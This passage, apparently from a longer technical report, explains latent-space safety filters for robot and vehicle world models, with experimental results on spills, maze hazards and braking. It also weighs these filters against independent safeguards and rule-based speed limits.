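Waiting for two more images turns a near miss into a collision. But the last row shows that predicting the hazard helps more than reacting to it quickly, because a car that brakes only after a surprise has already covered some of the distance it needed to stop. If the world model had assigned a realistic probability to someone emerging from behind the van, the planner could have slowed to 30 km/h beforehand, and the car would have stopped in time even with the longest delay.

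### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter tries to act before the failure becomes visible. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one in four steps:

1. They train a world model on successes, failures and random movements.
2. They label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative for the latents of those images and positive for others.
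3. They train two further networks on the model's rollouts. One estimates a safety value $V(z)$, and the other is a backup policy that chooses the safest available action.
4. While the robot works, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to. If its safety value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

The safety value satisfies

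$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent after action $a$. Suppose nothing has spilled yet, so $\ell(z)=1$, but even the best action leads to a latent with a value of −0.5. Then $V(z)=-0.5$, because the spill can no longer be avoided. In one simulated test, two blocks began to tip at step 14 and had fallen by step 28. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, while the safety value was already negative at step 14.

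In a simple driving simulation, the backup policy avoided an obstacle from 240 of 250 starting positions where avoidance was possible, compared with 246 for a policy that knew the car's exact state. In a simulated task where a robot lifts a block from between two others, the filter reduced the share of attempts that knocked over a block from 36% to 20% and raised the share that succeeded safely from 64% to 80%.

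The researchers then had a real Franka robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately used a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The filter didn't obstruct a second policy that already lifted the bag safely.

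The same filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. For one of these, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues note that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data have to include some failures.

Seo and colleagues extended the filter to also treat high disagreement as a failure. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the failure rate was 41% with no filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with the extended one. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. The extended filter also overrode 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the original.

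### Why the filter inherits the latent's omissions

Like the dynamics model, a filter that receives only the latent and the proposed action can't distinguish two scenes with the same latent. If the action is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other, the filter must be wrong in one of them, however much training it gets.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested the problem in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball. The maze contains a block that is clearly visible to the camera. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. They compared filters that used three different latents: the planner's own, one from a world model that also learned from safety labels, and one from a separate encoder trained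 only on those labels.

| Latent | Pairs told apart | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Planner's, trained with safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs: it refused the push in 484 pairs and allowed it in 116. The latent had lost the information about the block that the camera had recorded.

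Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of all hazards, and on recorded data each one did. Many of those hazards were collisions with walls, which a filter can anticipate without detecting the block. One filter accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, but a developer who checked only the overall rate would have judged all three equally safe.

When the planner was running, the filter on its latent still prevented most collisions, but it did so by stopping often. It reduced the share of episodes that ended in contact with a wall or the block from 48% without a filter to 4%, but it also kept the ball from reaching most goals. With the filter on the separate encoder, contact occurred in 7% of episodes, and the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter.

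The separate encoder had thousands of labelled examples because about 17% of the recorded actions were hazardous. Rare hazards would not provide that many. The encoder also depended on the same camera as the planner.

### Safeguards outside the predictor

These failures support the opposing view that severe hazards call for safeguards independent of the learned predictor. Wang and colleagues warn that components that share representations and data can fail together. In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, a paper mostly about deliberate attacks, Parmar (2026) argues that world models need "the same rigour as flight-control software or medical devices". This demand applies to the world model itself, but engineers in those fields also commonly add backup systems.

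The benefit of a safeguard depends on how independent it is of the world model. Suppose a world model and a radar-based emergency brake each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same hazard 1% of the time. If fog makes both miss in 5% of cases and their other misses are unrelated, this rises to about 5.3%. If the brake uses the world model's latent representation and misses the same hazards, it rises to 10%, so the brake provides no extra protection.

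A separate sensor can supply information the predictor never had, as the infrared camera did in Kim and colleagues' wax experiment. A human safety operator, like the one in the pedestrian-dummy trials, is another safeguard outside the model.

Rules can limit the harm without predicting what will happen. For example, a car could keep its speed low enough to stop before the nearest place from which somebody might emerge:

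$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

A car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s² must be travelling at no more than about 32 km/h to stop before a gap between parked vehicles 10 metres ahead. To set this limit, the car needs only the distance to the gap, which lidar can measure, so it doesn't have to recognise a child or estimate the chance that one is there.

### False stops and hazards that no rule names

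On a street lined with parked cars, the nearest gap is often only a metre ahead, and the same rule then limits the vehicle to about 6 km/h. A developer who finds that too slow has to accept some risk at each gap and estimate how likely someone is to step out, which makes the rule depend on a prediction again.

False stops can also cause crashes, because a car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. Suppose an emergency brake checks the road ten times a second and triggers wrongly once in a million checks. One car would stop for no reason about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 1,440 false stops a day. Better information doesn't remove all the interruptions. In the maze, a filter given the exact position of the block still braked in half the episodes and left the ball stuck in 22%.

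Stopping is not always safe either. Mootz and colleagues prove that their filter limits the risk only if the backup action keeps the system safe. Braking keeps a ball safe in a maze, but a car that stops in a fast lane may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. The robot holding wax over a hotplate created the danger by keeping still.

A rule also works only if its input is correct. A ban on entering deep water might have stopped the Waymo robotaxi that detected a flood, but a ban on entering closed lanes can't keep a car out of a lane it doesn't recognise as closed.

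Nakamura and colleagues developed their filter for failures that are difficult or impossible to specify by hand, such as spilling the contents of a soft bag. An engineer can make many spills less likely by limiting how fast the arm moves, but the robot can't use that limit to work out which end of the bag is open.
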